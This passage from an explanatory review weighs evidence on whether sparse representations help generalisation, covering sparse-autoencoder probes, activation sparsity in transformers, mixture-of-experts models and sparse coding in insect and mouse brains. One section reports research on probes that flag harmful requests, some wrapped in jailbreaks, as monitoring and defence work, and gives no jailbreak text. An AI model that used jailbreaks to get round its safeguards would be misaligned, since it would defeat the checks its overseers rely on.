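| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Label noise | From 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Changed distribution | Eight tasks with altered test prompts | Often worse than dense logistic regression |

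When labels are noisy or the data distribution changes, the researchers can't use validation data to tell which method will do best, so they compared one sparse probe directly with dense logistic regression.

The scarce-data result differs from what Coates and Ng found with images. One likely reason is that they started from raw pixels or simple image descriptors, so a non-linear encoder could add features that a linear classifier can't compute from those inputs. A language model's activations have already been through many layers of non-linear processing. Each unit of a sparse autoencoder applies a threshold to a weighted sum of those activations, and a dense probe can learn its own weighted sum directly.

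The changed prompts included translations, misspelt or altered names, and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single autoencoder unit did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

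This rule used only one unit, which is as sparse as a hypothesis can be, but it failed because its only feature was tied to English. Aaronson, Lee and Li's 2026 theorem about changed distributions doesn't cover such a case, because the relation between that feature and the right answer changed between training and testing.

Using fewer units helped a little in some cases. For three tasks where sparse probes transferred badly, the researchers had a language model rank the units in eight-unit probes by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant unit raised the AUC on changed prompts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third task appeared to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the prompts, so accidental features were probably not the main cause of the poor transfer.

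*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found more mixed results on how a model represents whether a question is answerable. The study trained probes on one dataset and tested them on four others. Dense probes did better than autoencoder units within a domain, but both transferred well to some datasets and badly to others.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse probes on detecting whether a user was asking a model for something harmful. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a count of its words.

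The training data had 4,046 prompts. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions absent from training. The researchers predicted that dense probes would do better on familiar kinds of prompt, and that sparse probes might do better on new kinds because they were less able to pick up accidental cues.

They found the opposite. The dense probe was nearly perfect everywhere, with an AUC of 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test, which used new kinds of prompt. A probe on a single autoencoder unit couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 units fitted it and were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the out-of-distribution test.

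The dense probe scored 0.999, so sparse probes could not beat it by a noticeable margin on this task. Their drop on the new prompts is still informative, because they had passed the in-distribution test and then failed where the simplicity argument predicts the greatest benefit.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

These failures may come from lost information rather than from sparsity. An autoencoder's few active units reconstruct the original activations only approximately, while a dense probe uses the full activations.

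Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction. This probe wasn't restricted to a few units, so any drop in its performance must have come from what the reconstruction left out or distorted. Its AUC was only 0.0018 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for new prompts of the familiar kind, but 0.048 lower for out-of-distribution prompts.

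The dictionary can also be a poor fit for the task. The DeepMind team had trained its original autoencoders on general text that included none of the model's own replies in conversation. Further training on chat data improved the sparse probes, but closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. The loss from reconstruction on out-of-distribution prompts fell only slightly, from 0.048 to 0.039.

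Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders with more active units gave better probes, while the total number of units made little difference. Autoencoders with more active units also reconstruct the activations more accurately, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of sparsity. The result is therefore not clear evidence against very sparse codes.

However, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs published between 2023 and 2024. Newer designs seemed to give slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

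Even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better. Smith and colleagues point out that it would contain units for misleading features as well as relevant ones. In the earlier red pixel example, it would have a unit for the pixel, and a sparse probe could use that unit. Smith and colleagues add that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case any probe limited to a few units would miss part of it.

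Kantamneni and colleagues suggest running the same comparison on small models whose true features are known, such as models trained on board games. That would show how much of the failure comes from bad dictionaries. Until then, the probing results are strong evidence against current sparse autoencoders as a way to improve generalisation, but weaker evidence against sparse codes in general.

### Where sparse codes helped

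Some studies did find gains. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported that sparse probes slightly outperformed dense ones at detecting biology-related misuse. They used each unit's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, not just its activity at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which sparse probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when they also gave the dense probes a good way to combine information from the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent benefit of sparsity had come from comparing a probe that used the whole prompt with one that didn't.

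They mention that Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also found that sparse probes did better than dense ones on safety-related datasets. But the sparse probes again used many tokens while the dense ones used only one, so the same objection may apply.

One of the 113 tasks uses CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, some of them wrongly. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority classification differed from the original label for 25% of them. They trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the models' classifications. On the sentences where the two differed, a probe using a single autoencoder unit did better than one using 128 units, which in turn did considerably better than the dense probe.

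A simplicity constraint should have this effect, because a rule limited to one unit has little capacity to learn the errors in its training labels. But the three probes were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the single unit must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones. Sparse probes also showed no advantage when the researchers flipped labels at random across all 113 tasks.

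Sparse autoencoders also helped people find misleading cues. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best units for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts in their data included questions. They removed this cue and others before their main comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a unit that separated human from AI-written text by its punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. They could find the same problem with a dense probe by checking which words and symbols it responded to most strongly. In both cases, any improvement in generalisation came from a person reading the units and correcting the data, not from the sparse code.

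### Purer units in 2026

One reason to expect sparse codes to generalise is that their units might be monosemantic, meaning each responds to a single recognisable concept. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, measured this in autoencoders trained on three image models. Each autoencoder had 8,192 units, of which the k-winners rule kept 32, 64 or 128 active. They scored each unit by the similarity among the images that activated it most strongly. They also measured class purity, the share of a unit's activating images that belong to the most common class among them.

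For one of the models, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the results were:

| Active units | Extra penalty | Variance reconstructed | Average monosemanticity | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | No | 83.9% | 0.155 | 0.065 |
| 64 | No | 80.8% | 0.239 | 0.127 |
| 32 | No | 77.6% | 0.346 | 0.244 |
| 32 | Yes | 78.0% | 0.474 | 0.384 |

Lower activity gave purer units but worse reconstructions. The extra penalty made units even purer without making the reconstructions worse. When a unit responds to an image too weakly to be among the k winners, the penalty pushes that response towards zero, so the unit tends to respond only to images where it is likely to win.

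This is good evidence that limiting activity affects what units represent, which the simplicity argument depends on. The purity measurements also used images from outside the training set, so the units' selectivity carried over to new images. When Jacquier and colleagues tested autoencoders trained on ImageNet on a different image collection, those trained with a penalty were nearly always still more monosemantic than those trained without one. They don't claim that the penalty reduced how much purity the units lost on the new collection.

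A second penalty, which concentrates each code on fewer strongly active units, improved the accuracy of probes limited to a few units. But these comparisons are all between sparse codes, so they don't show that a sparse probe would beat a dense one on the original activations. A unit with a clear meaning also doesn't necessarily generalise. The "living room" unit worked almost perfectly in English, but to generalise to French, it would have had to respond to a wider range of inputs.

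## Sparse activity in large trained models

Many transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, end up with few active units even though their training doesn't require it, unlike sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to keep few units active. These transformers also generalise well, and sparse activity may be part of the reason, but the fact that the two occur together doesn't show that it is.

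### Three per cent of the units

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A simple feed-forward layer computes V × ReLU(Kx). The matrix K maps the token's vector x to a wide layer of hidden ReLU units, and V maps their output back to the original size. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* measured how many of these hidden units are active in T5, a Google language model, and in ViT, an image classifier.

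Before training, about half of T5's units are active for each token, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% are active, or about 83 of the 3,072 units in a layer, and individual layers range from 1.1% to 12%. The average for a trained ViT is 6.3%. T5's activity is about as low on new data as on its training data.

Different tokens also activate different units, as in an SDR. In T5's first layer, 93.5% of the units were active for less than a tenth of the tokens, but none was inactive for all of them. The low activity therefore wasn't due to dead units, which never become active. A layer with many dead units can also have low activity, but it is effectively a smaller, denser layer.

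Larger models had a smaller percentage of their units active, with less than 1% active in many of the middle layers of a 32-layer T5. Widening the layers lowered this percentage but raised the number of units active per token.

### Sparse activity without any structure to find

If activity were low because the network had found simple structure in its data, it should stay high when the data have no such structure. The researchers tested this by training ViT on altered data:

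| Training data | Units active after training |
|---|---|
| Real images and labels | 6.3% on average |
| Real images, random labels | Under 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels in place of images | Under 10% in every layer |
| Random images and labels, never repeated | About 10% to 20% in the middle layers, less in the first four |

With entirely random labels, the network can only memorise, because no rule could generalise, but its activity was still low. Activity fell further when the researchers raised the share of random labels in steps up to 70%. In the last experiment, memorising couldn't help either, because the network never saw the same example twice, but far fewer than half its units stayed active.

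The researchers suggest that sparsity comes from the training process itself. Suppose the output is f = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the activity of unit j and vⱼ is its vector of outgoing weights, and the error is ½|f − y|² for a target y. The gradient of the error with respect to the activity of unit i is

(f − y) · vᵢ = aᵢ|vᵢ|² + Σ aⱼ(vⱼ · vᵢ) − y · vᵢ, where the sum is over all j other than i.

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random, so the last two terms are zero on average, whatever the target. The first term is positive for every active unit, so gradient descent tends to reduce that unit's activity. An active unit with random outgoing weights mostly adds noise to the output, and turning it down is the quickest way to reduce the error. The proof covers only the last layer at the start of training, before the weights depend on the data.

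### Lowering the limit further

To see what happens when activity is even lower, the researchers added the k-winners rule to the feed-forward layers. T5 with 64 active units per layer and ViT with 256 came close to the accuracy of the ordinary models. They then tested a ViT with 128 active units, about 4% of each layer, more thoroughly on ImageNet:

| Test | Ordinary ViT | ViT with 128 active units |
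|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy after training with 40% random labels | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy with impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy with shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |
| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

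The limit made no difference on clean images, so it didn't improve in-distribution generalisation. It did help with noisy images, in line with Ahmad and Scheinkman's results on digits and speech.

The results with random labels are good evidence that a limit on activity can act as a regulariser. With 80% random labels, the ordinary network's accuracy on new images began to fall after about 45,000 training steps, while its accuracy on the training data kept rising. The sparse network kept improving on new images until training ended. Stopping the ordinary network's training earlier, a common way to prevent memorisation, would presumably remove part of the difference.

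Asghari, Ram and Sinha found almost the opposite in much smaller networks, where k-winners layers fitted the training data more closely than ReLU layers but did no better on new data. They did not deliberately corrupt the labels, so limiting activity may help mainly when there are many wrong labels to memorise.

### Language models since ReLU

Most recent language models no longer use plain ReLU. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that models such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral multiply the output of a smooth activation function by a second set of weighted sums of the input. The smooth function rarely gives exactly zero, so these models largely lack the natural sparsity of older transformers.

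These models do have many units with very small values. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many of them a model can do without. For each token, they kept the units with the largest absolute values until these added up to a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. With values of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and a share of 80%, for example, only the first two units stay active. They then looked for the lowest activity level at which a model kept 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over nine standard tests:

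| Gemma 3 model | Activity level needed, base version | Activity level needed, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 41% | 37% |
| 12 billion | 31% | 21% |
| 27 billion | 26% | 16% |

Larger models generally needed a smaller share of their units, though the trend was less regular in other model families and the share varied between tasks. These figures show how much activity a model can lose before its accuracy drops noticeably, but they don't show that sparsity improves the model. One reasoning model improved modestly on a test of truthfulness at moderate sparsity, but it got worse faster than its ordinary counterpart on a test of general knowledge.

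Models that use a squared version of ReLU still become sparse by themselves. *BitSparse* (2026) found that on average only 7.3% of the feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, were non-zero, and no batch of text averaged more than 8.3%. In a small GPT-style model, the activity level fell from about 50% to 18% during training.

Engineers mostly want sparse activity because it saves computation. Chong You and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 in which about 8% of the feed-forward units are active and each token attends to at most 256 others. It closely matched the original on standard tests with 40% of the computation, but it didn't generalise better. Earlier ways of reintroducing sparsity had often made models worse.

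Imposing sparsity can also have side effects. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) reports that silencing activations in a trained model shifts its internal representations, and proposes a correction that reduces the shift. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) instead used an L1 penalty from the start of training. Activity settled at a low level after about 1,000 steps, but at the recommended penalty more than 30% of units were never active during a training step of about a million tokens. This had no evident effect on performance, but it means part of the measured sparsity came from units the model wasn't using.

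### Activity on unfamiliar inputs

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied how a language model's activity changes when its inputs are harder or less familiar. They looked at the last hidden state, the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Their main measure is the share of the vector's total squared activity that comes from its largest 5% or 10% of values. A higher share means more concentrated activity, even if every value is non-zero.

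The researchers made tasks harder by using more difficult maths problems, adding wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, contradicting what the model had learned, or lengthening the text. Each change made the last hidden state more concentrated on average. With contradictory information, for example, the share in the top 5% rose by about 6 percentage points.

It is hard to say how far these inputs are from a commercial model's training data, so Jin and colleagues also trained their own models on artificial facts linked by logical rules. Results for the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, after 2,500 steps were:

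| Test cases | Accuracy | Squared activity in the top 5% of values |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the training data | 81% | 29.60% |
| New facts, same distribution | 63% | 29.75% |
| New facts, different distribution | 38% | 30.11% |

The vectors were most concentrated where the model generalised worst. Concentration also rose early in training, to a peak of about 32%, then fell to about 28% while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues conclude that a model develops dense representations of inputs it has learned well, and that its representations of unfamiliar inputs remain sparser because this development is incomplete.

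However, the differences in the table are tiny, and the smaller models showed no clear trend. None of these vectors is sparse in the sense of an SDR. Even with independent random values from a normal distribution, the largest 5% by magnitude would account for 27.9% of the squared activity. The results are therefore weak evidence that sparse activity harms generalisation, but they count against treating a more concentrated representation as a sign that the model has learned a good general rule.

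### Sparse units from noisy training

Bricken and colleagues propose that networks become sparse because they have to cope with noise. They added random noise to images and trained a network with one layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct the clean versions. With more noise, fewer units were active for each image.

To explain this, they averaged the reconstruction error over the noise and found that noisy training rewards three things:

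- **Inactive units.** Noise changes every unit's weighted sum, but ReLU blocks the change if the sum stays below zero.
- **A wide margin.** If a unit's sum is far from zero, noise rarely switches the unit on or off.
- **Specialised weights.** Two active units with similar weights respond to the same noise, so their errors add up. Units with different weights avoid this.

This reverses step 1 of the argument about SDRs, because here the need to tolerate noise makes the codes sparse.

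The networks stayed sparse after the researchers gradually removed the noise, so they could check whether the sparser networks also did better on clean data:

| Network | Activity level, ordinary and noisy training | Performance without noise |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, classifying CIFAR-10 features | 66%; 55% or 45%, depending on the noise | Rose from 93.4% to 94.3% at both noise levels |
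| Small GPT-2, three feed-forward layers | 17%, 18% and 30%; 6%, 2% and 13% | No significant change |
| AlexNet, an image classifier | Lower after noisy training, because of dead units | Fell from 82% to about 62% |

In the first network, accuracy was the same at 55% and 45% activity, so it didn't keep rising as activity fell. The gain may have come from the noise itself, since adding noise to training data is an old regularisation method. AlexNet still classified all its training images correctly after the noise was gone, but did about 20 points worse on new ones. Reducing the number of dead units didn't fix this, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that AlexNet's convolutional layers don't work well with noisy training.

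### Flat minima

Ordinary training is itself noisy, because stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. This noise tends to move networks towards flat minima. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relate these minima to sparse activity.

A minimum is a setting of the weights where the training error is lower than at any nearby setting. It is flat if small changes to the weights barely increase the error, and sharp if they increase it a lot. Flat minima often generalise better. One explanation is that the error on new data is lowest at a slightly different setting, which matters little if the error is low throughout the surrounding region. Another is that the weights need less precision, an idea Muthukumar and Sulam's bound also uses.

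The relation to sparsity is easiest to see for a single input x. If unit j is active, the gradient of the error with respect to its incoming weights is gⱼx, where gⱼ measures how strongly the error depends on that unit's activity. If the unit is inactive, the gradient is zero. The squared length of the gradient for the whole layer is therefore the sum of gⱼ²|x|² over the active units. Averaged over the training data, this gives

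average number of active units = F / (average of gⱼ²|x|² over the active units),

where F is the average squared gradient. Peng and colleagues prove that F equals a quantity they call augmented flatness. It adds up the curvature of the error in the direction of each weight, plus a similar term for the predicted probabilities. Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter minimum. They extend the result to transformers by treating each token as if it had its own copy of the weights.

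Earlier explanations assumed shallow networks, a single training step or special training methods, so this result is much more general. But it holds for ReLU networks whether or not they generalise, and it doesn't show that flatness causes sparsity. Flatness can change greatly while sparsity and generalisation stay the same. For example, if we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function and the same units are active, but the unit's contribution to F and its gⱼ²|x|² both fall by a factor of 100.

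Peng and colleagues also measured both parts of the ratio while training ViT. The numerator, F, rose during training, especially at the beginning. The number of active units fell only because the denominator rose faster. By this measure, the networks became sparser without becoming flatter. Late in training on ImageNet, activity rose again.

Even if flatness contributes to sparsity, this wouldn't show that sparsity improves generalisation. Noise in training could lead to flat minima, which generalise well, and separately push units below zero. Sparser networks would then tend to generalise better, but forcing a network to be sparser would not help. Researchers have to change the activity level directly to tell these possibilities apart, as with the k-winners rule. Applying that rule to ViT made the network more robust to noise and wrong labels but left accuracy on clean images unchanged.

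### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models have a different kind of sparsity. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. Routing works as follows:

1. A small component called the router computes a score for each expert from the token's vector.
2. The k experts with the highest scores process the token.
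3. The layer adds up their outputs, with weights that depend on the scores.

The weight of a chosen expert i is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over the chosen experts, where s is the score. If k is 2 and the highest scores are 2 and 1, the two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Training usually penalises uneven use of the experts, for much the same reason that a k-winners layer uses boosting.

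Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained many mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer, with 2 to 16 active for each token. Sparsity here means the share of inactive experts, so a model that uses 8 of 128 experts is 93.75% sparse.

With more experts but the same number active, the models got better at predicting both their training text and held-out text. They also improved on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The researchers class both as memorisation tasks, although HellaSwag also tests common sense. On school maths problems, adding experts improved results up to a point, then made them worse.

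The best sparsity also depended on how many parameters were active for each token. When few were active, sparser models did better on every kind of task. When many were active, sparser models still did better on the memorisation tasks, but denser ones did better at maths. Models trained on code showed the same pattern in programming tests. Further training on maths with reinforcement learning improved the models, but neither this nor taking the most common of 128 answers to each problem removed the disadvantage of having too many experts.

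An earlier paper, *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), likewise found that extra experts help with memorisation more than with reasoning. If sparsity acted as a simplicity constraint, we would expect roughly the opposite, since such a constraint should make memorisation harder. Memorisation improves because these models become sparser by adding experts, which gives them more parameters in which to store facts.

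The weaker reasoning of sparser models may have causes other than sparsity itself. When the amount of training text is fixed, adding experts leaves each one with less to learn from. Maths results were best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues expect that with more data, sparser models might also be best for reasoning. Using more experts per token also increases the computation per token, which could help with reasoning regardless of the share of inactive experts.

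An expert also differs from a unit in an SDR. Two inputs that activate the same units of an SDR are indistinguishable, but two tokens sent to the same eight experts can still produce very different outputs, because each expert is a network that computes a new vector from the token it receives. No later step compares sets of experts by counting how many they share, so the calculations about overlaps and false matches don't apply. There are also only about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 128, far fewer than the number of possible codes in a typical SDR.

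Each expert has its own hidden units, many of which contribute little for a given token. Szatkowski and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, and found that the share of units that could be dropped was at least as large in its experts as in ordinary feed-forward layers. The closest equivalent to an SDR in such a model is the set of active units inside the chosen experts, and Nakamura and colleagues did not vary its sparsity.

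## Recordings and interventions in animal brains

Much of the appeal of SDRs comes from the idea that brains use them. Recordings can show whether few neurons are active at a time, but not whether this helps an animal learn, because evolution could have favoured low activity for other reasons. To test for a benefit, researchers have to change how many neurons respond and then measure what the animal can still do.

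### How many neurons are active?

*Learning in Brains and Machines (2)* gives a range for the cortex based on reviews of the evidence, and Bricken and colleagues cite an estimate by Attwell and Laughlin (2001) for the whole brain. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* covers the part of an insect's brain that stores memories of smells, where projection neurons carry information about a smell to about 2,000 Kenyon cells.

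Granule cells in the cerebellum correspond to the large layer in the models described earlier. Fleming, Field and colleagues (2024), in *Local synaptic inhibition mediates cerebellar granule cell pattern separation*, imaged these cells in awake mice, using a protein that glows when a cell is active. *Serial processing of kinematic signals by cerebellar circuitry during voluntary whisking* (2017) reports recordings from mice moving their whiskers, and *Motor context dominates output from purkinje cell functional regions* (2019) cites earlier work on electric fish.

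| Neurons | Situation | Method | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, layers 2 and 3 | Various species and areas | Imaging and other methods | 20% to 50% |
| Whole brain | Any given time | Estimate | 15% |
| Fly projection neurons | A smell | Electrical recording | 59% |
| Fly Kenyon cells | A smell | Electrical recording | 6% |
| Mouse granule cells | A tone | Imaging | 5.2% |
| Mouse granule cells | A puff of air on the face | Imaging | 1.1% |
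| Mouse granule cells | Moving the whiskers | Electrical recording | About a third |
| Electric fish granule cells | Producing an electric pulse | Electrical recording | About 20% |

Only the response to an air puff falls within Numenta's usual range of up to 2%.

Low activity alone doesn't make a representation an SDR. Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, report that a minority of cortical neurons produces most of the impulses. If the same minority responded to every stimulus, its activity would reveal little about which one was present. The mushroom body is a better example of an SDR because different smells activate different sets of its Kenyon cells.

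### Why the estimates differ

The disagreement is greatest for the cerebellum. Classic theory predicted very sparse activity in granule cells, but *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* (2018) describes imaging by three laboratories that found large populations active at once when mice or zebrafish responded to a stimulus, and when mice licked or pressed a lever. Ozden, Dombeck and colleagues (2012) saw activity rise across the granule cells of running mice (*Widespread State-Dependent Shifts in Cerebellar Activity in Locomoting Mice*). Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017) found a significant fraction of granule cells responding at any given time in zebrafish following a moving pattern with their eyes (*Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*). According to *Prediction signals in the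 cerebellum* (2020), such responses can be redundant as well as dense.

Part of the difference may come from what the animals were doing. Fleming and colleagues wanted to isolate the response to a single tone or puff, so they discarded trials in which the mouse moved. A running mouse receives many more signals at once.

The measured fraction of active cells also depends on the length of time over which activity is counted. The figure of one third for moving whiskers includes every cell that was active at some point during the movement, but each cell may respond only to certain whisker positions. If each active cell covered a tenth of the whisker's range, only about 3% of all granule cells would be active at any one position.

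Researchers can also overestimate activity because electrodes usually find neurons by their impulses, so silent cells are easily missed. Imaging shows many cells at once, but silent ones can still be hard to count. Fleming and colleagues had to estimate the total number of cells from the size of those they could detect. *What Can We Learn from Synaptic Connectivity Maps about Cerebellar Internal Models?* (2022) suggests that a mix of anatomical, physiological and technical issues may explain the conflicting results.

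Other problems make activity look sparser than it is. Many recordings come from anaesthetised animals, and anaesthesia may reduce activity. A neuron that responds to a particular texture will seem silent if the experimenter shows only plain bars. Buchan (2019), in *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse*, adds that responses that vary between trials can make activity look sparse. Suppose 30% of neurons can respond to a tone, but each does so on only one trial in ten. Only 3% are then active on a typical trial, but they are mostly different neurons each time, so a system that matches codes by their overlap would fail to recognise the tone.

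Neural codes in real brains vary a lot, even when the stimulus is the same. When Fleming and colleagues played mice the same tone repeatedly, the sets of granule cells that responded had an average correlation of only 0.22 between repetitions.

### Blocking one neuron in each half of a fly's brain

*Sparse, decorrelated odor coding in the mushroom body enhances learned odor discrimination* (Lin, Bygrave and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known test of whether sparse activity is useful. Each half of a fruit fly's brain has one anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron. Kenyon cells excite this neuron, and it inhibits all of them. The more Kenyon cells fire, the harder it is for others to fire, much as the k-winners rule limits activity in an artificial layer.

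The researchers used a protein that stops a neuron from passing on signals at 32 °C but not at 21 °C. Their genetic method randomly put the protein in both APL neurons, one, or neither, so flies of the same strain could serve as experimental animals and controls. They tested 694 flies, then dissected each one to see which neurons had the protein.

Imaging showed that blocking APL made the Kenyon cells' responses to smells denser and more alike. For the learning test, the similar smells were two mixtures of the same chemicals, in ratios of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The dissimilar smells were the first mixture and δ-decalactone, a chemical that only weakly stimulates a fly's smell receptors. Blocking APL made the codes for the two mixtures overlap more, but it didn't make the code for δ-decalactone denser or more like the code for the first mixture.

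Each fly first chose between two smells, one at each end of a small chamber. It then received electric shocks for a minute while smelling the first mixture, and five minutes later it chose again. Its score was the increase in the share of time it spent on the side with the other smell.

With dissimilar smells, flies with both APL neurons blocked did as well as the controls. Both groups did worse at 32 °C than at 21 °C, with no significant extra effect of blocking (P = 0.53). With similar smells, blocking both neurons impaired learned discrimination at 32 °C but not at 21 °C (P = 0.0012). The difference between the two pairs of smells was also significant (P = 0.009). These comparisons used groups of 16 to 55 flies. Blocking only one APL neuron had a slight effect that wasn't statistically significant.

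This is good evidence that a sparse code helps an animal discriminate. A fly that had learned to avoid one mixture got a low score if it also avoided the other. The experiment therefore supports the claim that sparse codes keep memories separate, but it doesn't test whether they help with new cases.

The results also support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that sparse coding matters only insofar as it makes the codes for different smells overlap less. Earlier studies had made APL produce less of its inhibitory transmitter, and one of them found that flies became better at learning about dissimilar smells. When Lin and colleagues repeated this milder treatment, Kenyon cells responded slightly more strongly but the code stayed just as sparse.

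Blocking APL might also have effects unrelated to sparseness. To rule this out, researchers would have to activate chosen sets of Kenyon cells and vary their number and overlap directly, which wasn't possible in 2014. But a different intervention had a similar result. According to *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, giving each Kenyon cell more inputs made the cells more active and the flies worse at telling similar smells apart.

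### Blocking inhibition in mice

Fleming and colleagues did a related experiment in the cerebellum, using a drug that blocked inhibition only on the granule cells:

| Measure | Inhibition intact | Inhibition blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cells responding to a tone | 5.2% | 13.1% |
| Cells responding to an air puff | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| Overlap between responses to different tones | 53% | 90% |
| Overlap between responses to puffs of different strength | 6% | 16% |
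| Correlation between responses to the same tone | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Here, the denser code was less consistent because many of the extra cells responded unreliably, whereas in the models with random connections, sparser codes were noisier. In the mouse with the most data, a classifier could identify tones from the granule cells' responses when inhibition was intact, but performed below chance when inhibition was blocked.

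The researchers then trained mice to close an eye when they heard a tone that predicted an air puff. After training, the mice closed the eye on 80% of trials, but blocking inhibition impaired the learned response.

However, these mice had learned with inhibition intact. Changing a code after training can disrupt a memory even if the animal could have learned just as well with the new code. *A computational model of the cerebellar granular layer calibrated to experimental data* (2025) reproduced the drop in performance, but its classifier had also learned with inhibition intact. Lin and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because their flies stayed at the same temperature throughout training and testing.

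### Tests of generalisation

In *Flexible specificity of memory in Drosophila depends on a comparison between choices*, Modi, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2023) measured generalisation and discrimination in the same kind of fly. They used two similar smells, pentyl acetate and butyl acetate, and a quite different one, ethyl lactate. A fly that has learned to avoid pentyl acetate should choose butyl acetate over it, but should generalise and avoid butyl acetate when the alternative is ethyl lactate.

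The researchers confined learning to one part of the mushroom body by artificially activating a single type of dopamine neuron instead of giving electric shocks. Flies did well at both tasks when learning was confined to one region, but when it was confined to another, they generalised well and were poor at telling the similar smells apart.

Recordings from the first region's output neuron suggest how the flies could both generalise between similar smells and tell them apart. After training, the neuron responded equally weakly to both smells when each came alone. But when the untrained smell came immediately after the trained one, the response to it was almost as strong as before training. Flies also moved upwind more strongly when the trained smell changed directly to the untrained one than when the order was reversed, and a gap of 25 seconds between the smells removed the difference. The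 Kenyon cells' responses didn't account for this effect. The same sparse code can therefore support either generalisation or discrimination, depending on how later neurons use it and on the order of the smells.

Other experiments changed how much flies generalise without directly setting the activity level. In *Spacing effect improves generalization in biological and artificial systems* (2026), researchers trained flies to avoid 3-octanol and then tested them with the similar 1-octanol. The flies generalised within three minutes of training, and longer gaps between training trials improved generalisation. *Aversive olfactory associative memory loses odor specificity over time* (2017) reports that learned avoidance spreads to an unfamiliar smell as a memory ages. Generalisation also depends on the fly's age. In *Aberrant dopaminergic activity during consolidation causes age-related memory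 generalization in Drosophila* (2026), the cells that stored a memory responded more to the trained smell than to a new one in young flies, but about equally to both in old flies.

APL may help to set this balance. *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* (2020) describes flies that learned to treat a mixture differently from its two components. After one round of training, they responded to the mixture as if it were one of the components, and after five rounds they distinguished the mixture from its components. The paper proposes that a change in APL's activity could cause the shift. *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* (2018) makes a similar suggestion for fly larvae. It also reports that larvae became worse at learning about a single smell when APL was either much less or much more active than usual. Very strong inhibition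 may silence the Kenyon cells altogether.

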